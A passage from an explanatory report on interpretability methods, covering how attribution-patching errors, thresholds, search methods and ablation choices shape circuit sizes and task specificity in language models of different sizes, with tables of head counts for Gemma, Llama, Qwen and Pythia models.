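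These errors could create a trend with size or hide one. If attention is more often saturated in larger models, attribution patching will miss more of their components and make their circuits look too small. If self-repair weakens with size, larger models will have fewer near-cancellations, and their circuits will look bigger by comparison. The effect also depends on how a study uses the scores. When researchers keep adding components until the circuit works, a poor ranking makes the circuit larger, because they add many useless components before they reach the missing ones. That may be why EAP-IG fell further behind ACDC as the Pythia models grew.

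Kramár and colleagues describe a way to put an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any component the ranking missed. They set aside the top-ranked components, patch random groups of the others, and compare groups that contain a given component with groups that don't. If the limit is below the cut-off at every model size, missed components can't explain a difference in the counts.

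### Circuits that recur across examples but not only for one task

Even a perfectly measured set of heads may not be very specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks are addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the color of an object, and the easy and hard sets of ARC school science questions. Several of the prompt sets come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a 2025 collection of tasks for comparing interpretability methods.

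The researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, usually by taking the top 10% of heads and MLPs. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. With EAP-IG, an average of 89% of the components in an example's circuit were also in the task's circuit, so the circuits were fairly consistent. When the task's circuit included only components that appeared in every example's circuit, the average fell to 39%.

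The circuits were much less task-specific. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the other tasks' circuits. Circuits for different tasks had an average pairwise Jaccard similarity of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs.

Yet on most tasks, removing the circuit did far more damage than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs, which is the usual test. Researchers who used only this test would conclude that they had found the circuit for addition or IOI, when much of what they had found supports all six tasks.

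Single MLP neurons gave the opposite result. Removing a task's own neurons did 29 points more damage than removing another task's, but only 4% of a typical example's neurons came from the task's set. The researchers acknowledge that larger models might have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific. If so, the part of a head count that reflects general processing would shrink with size, and counts from small and large models would measure different things.

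A single task can also contain several subtasks. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition in Gemma 2 2B into 64 cases by the number of digits in each operand. He scored the importance of every edge in each case and grouped cases whose edge rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, which gave about five groups. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from those with the longer number second, and swapping the lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. Two studies of addition could therefore find different circuits in the same model if they used operands of different lengths.

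### Threshold, method and ablation type

The same five models show how much a head count can depend on the threshold. All of them get IOI right every time, and the average circuits for single examples contain the following numbers of heads:

| Components kept | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 48.2 | 88.7 |
| Top 20% | 21.9 | 114.2 | 204.0 |
| Top 30% | 45.4 | 182.9 | 321.6 |

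At 10% of components, Qwen3-4B seems to use almost 50 times as many heads as Gemma 2 2B. At 30%, it uses 7 times as many. Neither ratio is much evidence of how the models do IOI. The rule fixes the total number of components, and EAP-IG ranks MLPs so highly that they fill nearly all of Gemma's 24 places at 10%. Once most of Gemma's 26 MLPs are included, additional places go to heads.

The search method also affects what share of a circuit is heads. Relevance patching (RelP) resembles attribution patching but changes the gradient calculation to pass credit for the answer back through the layers with less distortion. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B at the 10% setting, heads make up 5% of the circuit with EAP-IG and 81% with RelP. Across models and tasks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits of different tasks.

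By contrast, the type of ablation made little difference. The drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. Drori found that mean ablation made a pronoun circuit about ten times larger, but that search used ablation to determine which nodes the circuit needed. Here the researchers used ablation only to test circuits they had already chosen. Ablation type can therefore greatly change a circuit's size even if it hardly affects the measured importance of a given circuit.

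Sun avoids choosing a threshold by keeping a score for every edge and comparing the full rankings. This works within one model, but the edges of a small model have no exact counterparts in a large one. For comparing models of different sizes, the nearest equivalent is the curve of circuit size against performance that Heimersheim and Nanda suggest.

### Controls for a comparison across sizes

The models first need to perform equally well on the task, measured with the same prompts and metric. Gupta and colleagues come close to this: all six of their Pythia models have 99–100% accuracy on IOI and logit differences between 3.95 and 5.05. Pythia-1.4B and 6.9B had logit differences of about 4 in that study but only about 0.5 in *Architecture, Not Scale*, so the low values behind the latter's heads-to-80% counts probably reflect its prompts rather than a lack of ability in the models.

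The search method, type of ablation and threshold should also be the same at every size. The threshold should be a level of performance or damage, not a fixed number or share of heads. Removing the top ten retrieval heads took away 1.3 to 3.7 logits depending on the Pythia model, so Gupta and colleagues also compared the models at equal deficits. Researchers can check whether repair distorts the result by reporting the heads' direct contribution alongside the loss at the output.

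Researchers can compare the damage from removing a circuit's heads with two baselines. The first removes the same number of random heads, preferably from the same layers, to test whether the damage exceeds what any removal of that size would cause. The second removes the heads found for an unrelated task, to test whether the damage is specific to the original task. This test is less common, but most of the circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* failed it.

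Researchers should use one set of prompts to choose the heads and another to test them. Gupta and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to choose heads and set the amount of damage, then 2,000 new ones for the main test. In Pythia-1.4B, the damage on the new prompts was 12% below the target, an error they would have missed if they had reused the first set. To measure how much the results vary between training runs, researchers also need several models of each size.

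Finally, a comparison should report both the number of heads and their share of the total. Gupta and colleagues' data show why. They counted a head as a retrieval head if it passed a lenient test of its attention to the names. They also counted the backup heads that supplied 90% of the helpful response when retrieval heads were removed:

| Model | Heads in total | Retrieval heads | Backup heads |
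|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 98 (26%) | 9 (2.3%) |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 27 (21%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 105 (27%) | 14 (3.6%) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 283 (28%) | 19 (1.9%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 266 (26%) | 32 (3.1%) |
| Pythia-12B | 1,440 | 389 (27%) | 34 (2.4%) |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of retrieval heads quadruples, but their share of all heads barely changes. The number changes little between models with the same layout, rising from 98 to 105 in one pair and falling from 283 to 266 in the other. It seems to depend on the number of heads available rather than the number of parameters. The number of backup heads, by contrast, rises by more than half within each pair, from 9 to 14 and from 19 to 32, which a difference in layout can't explain.
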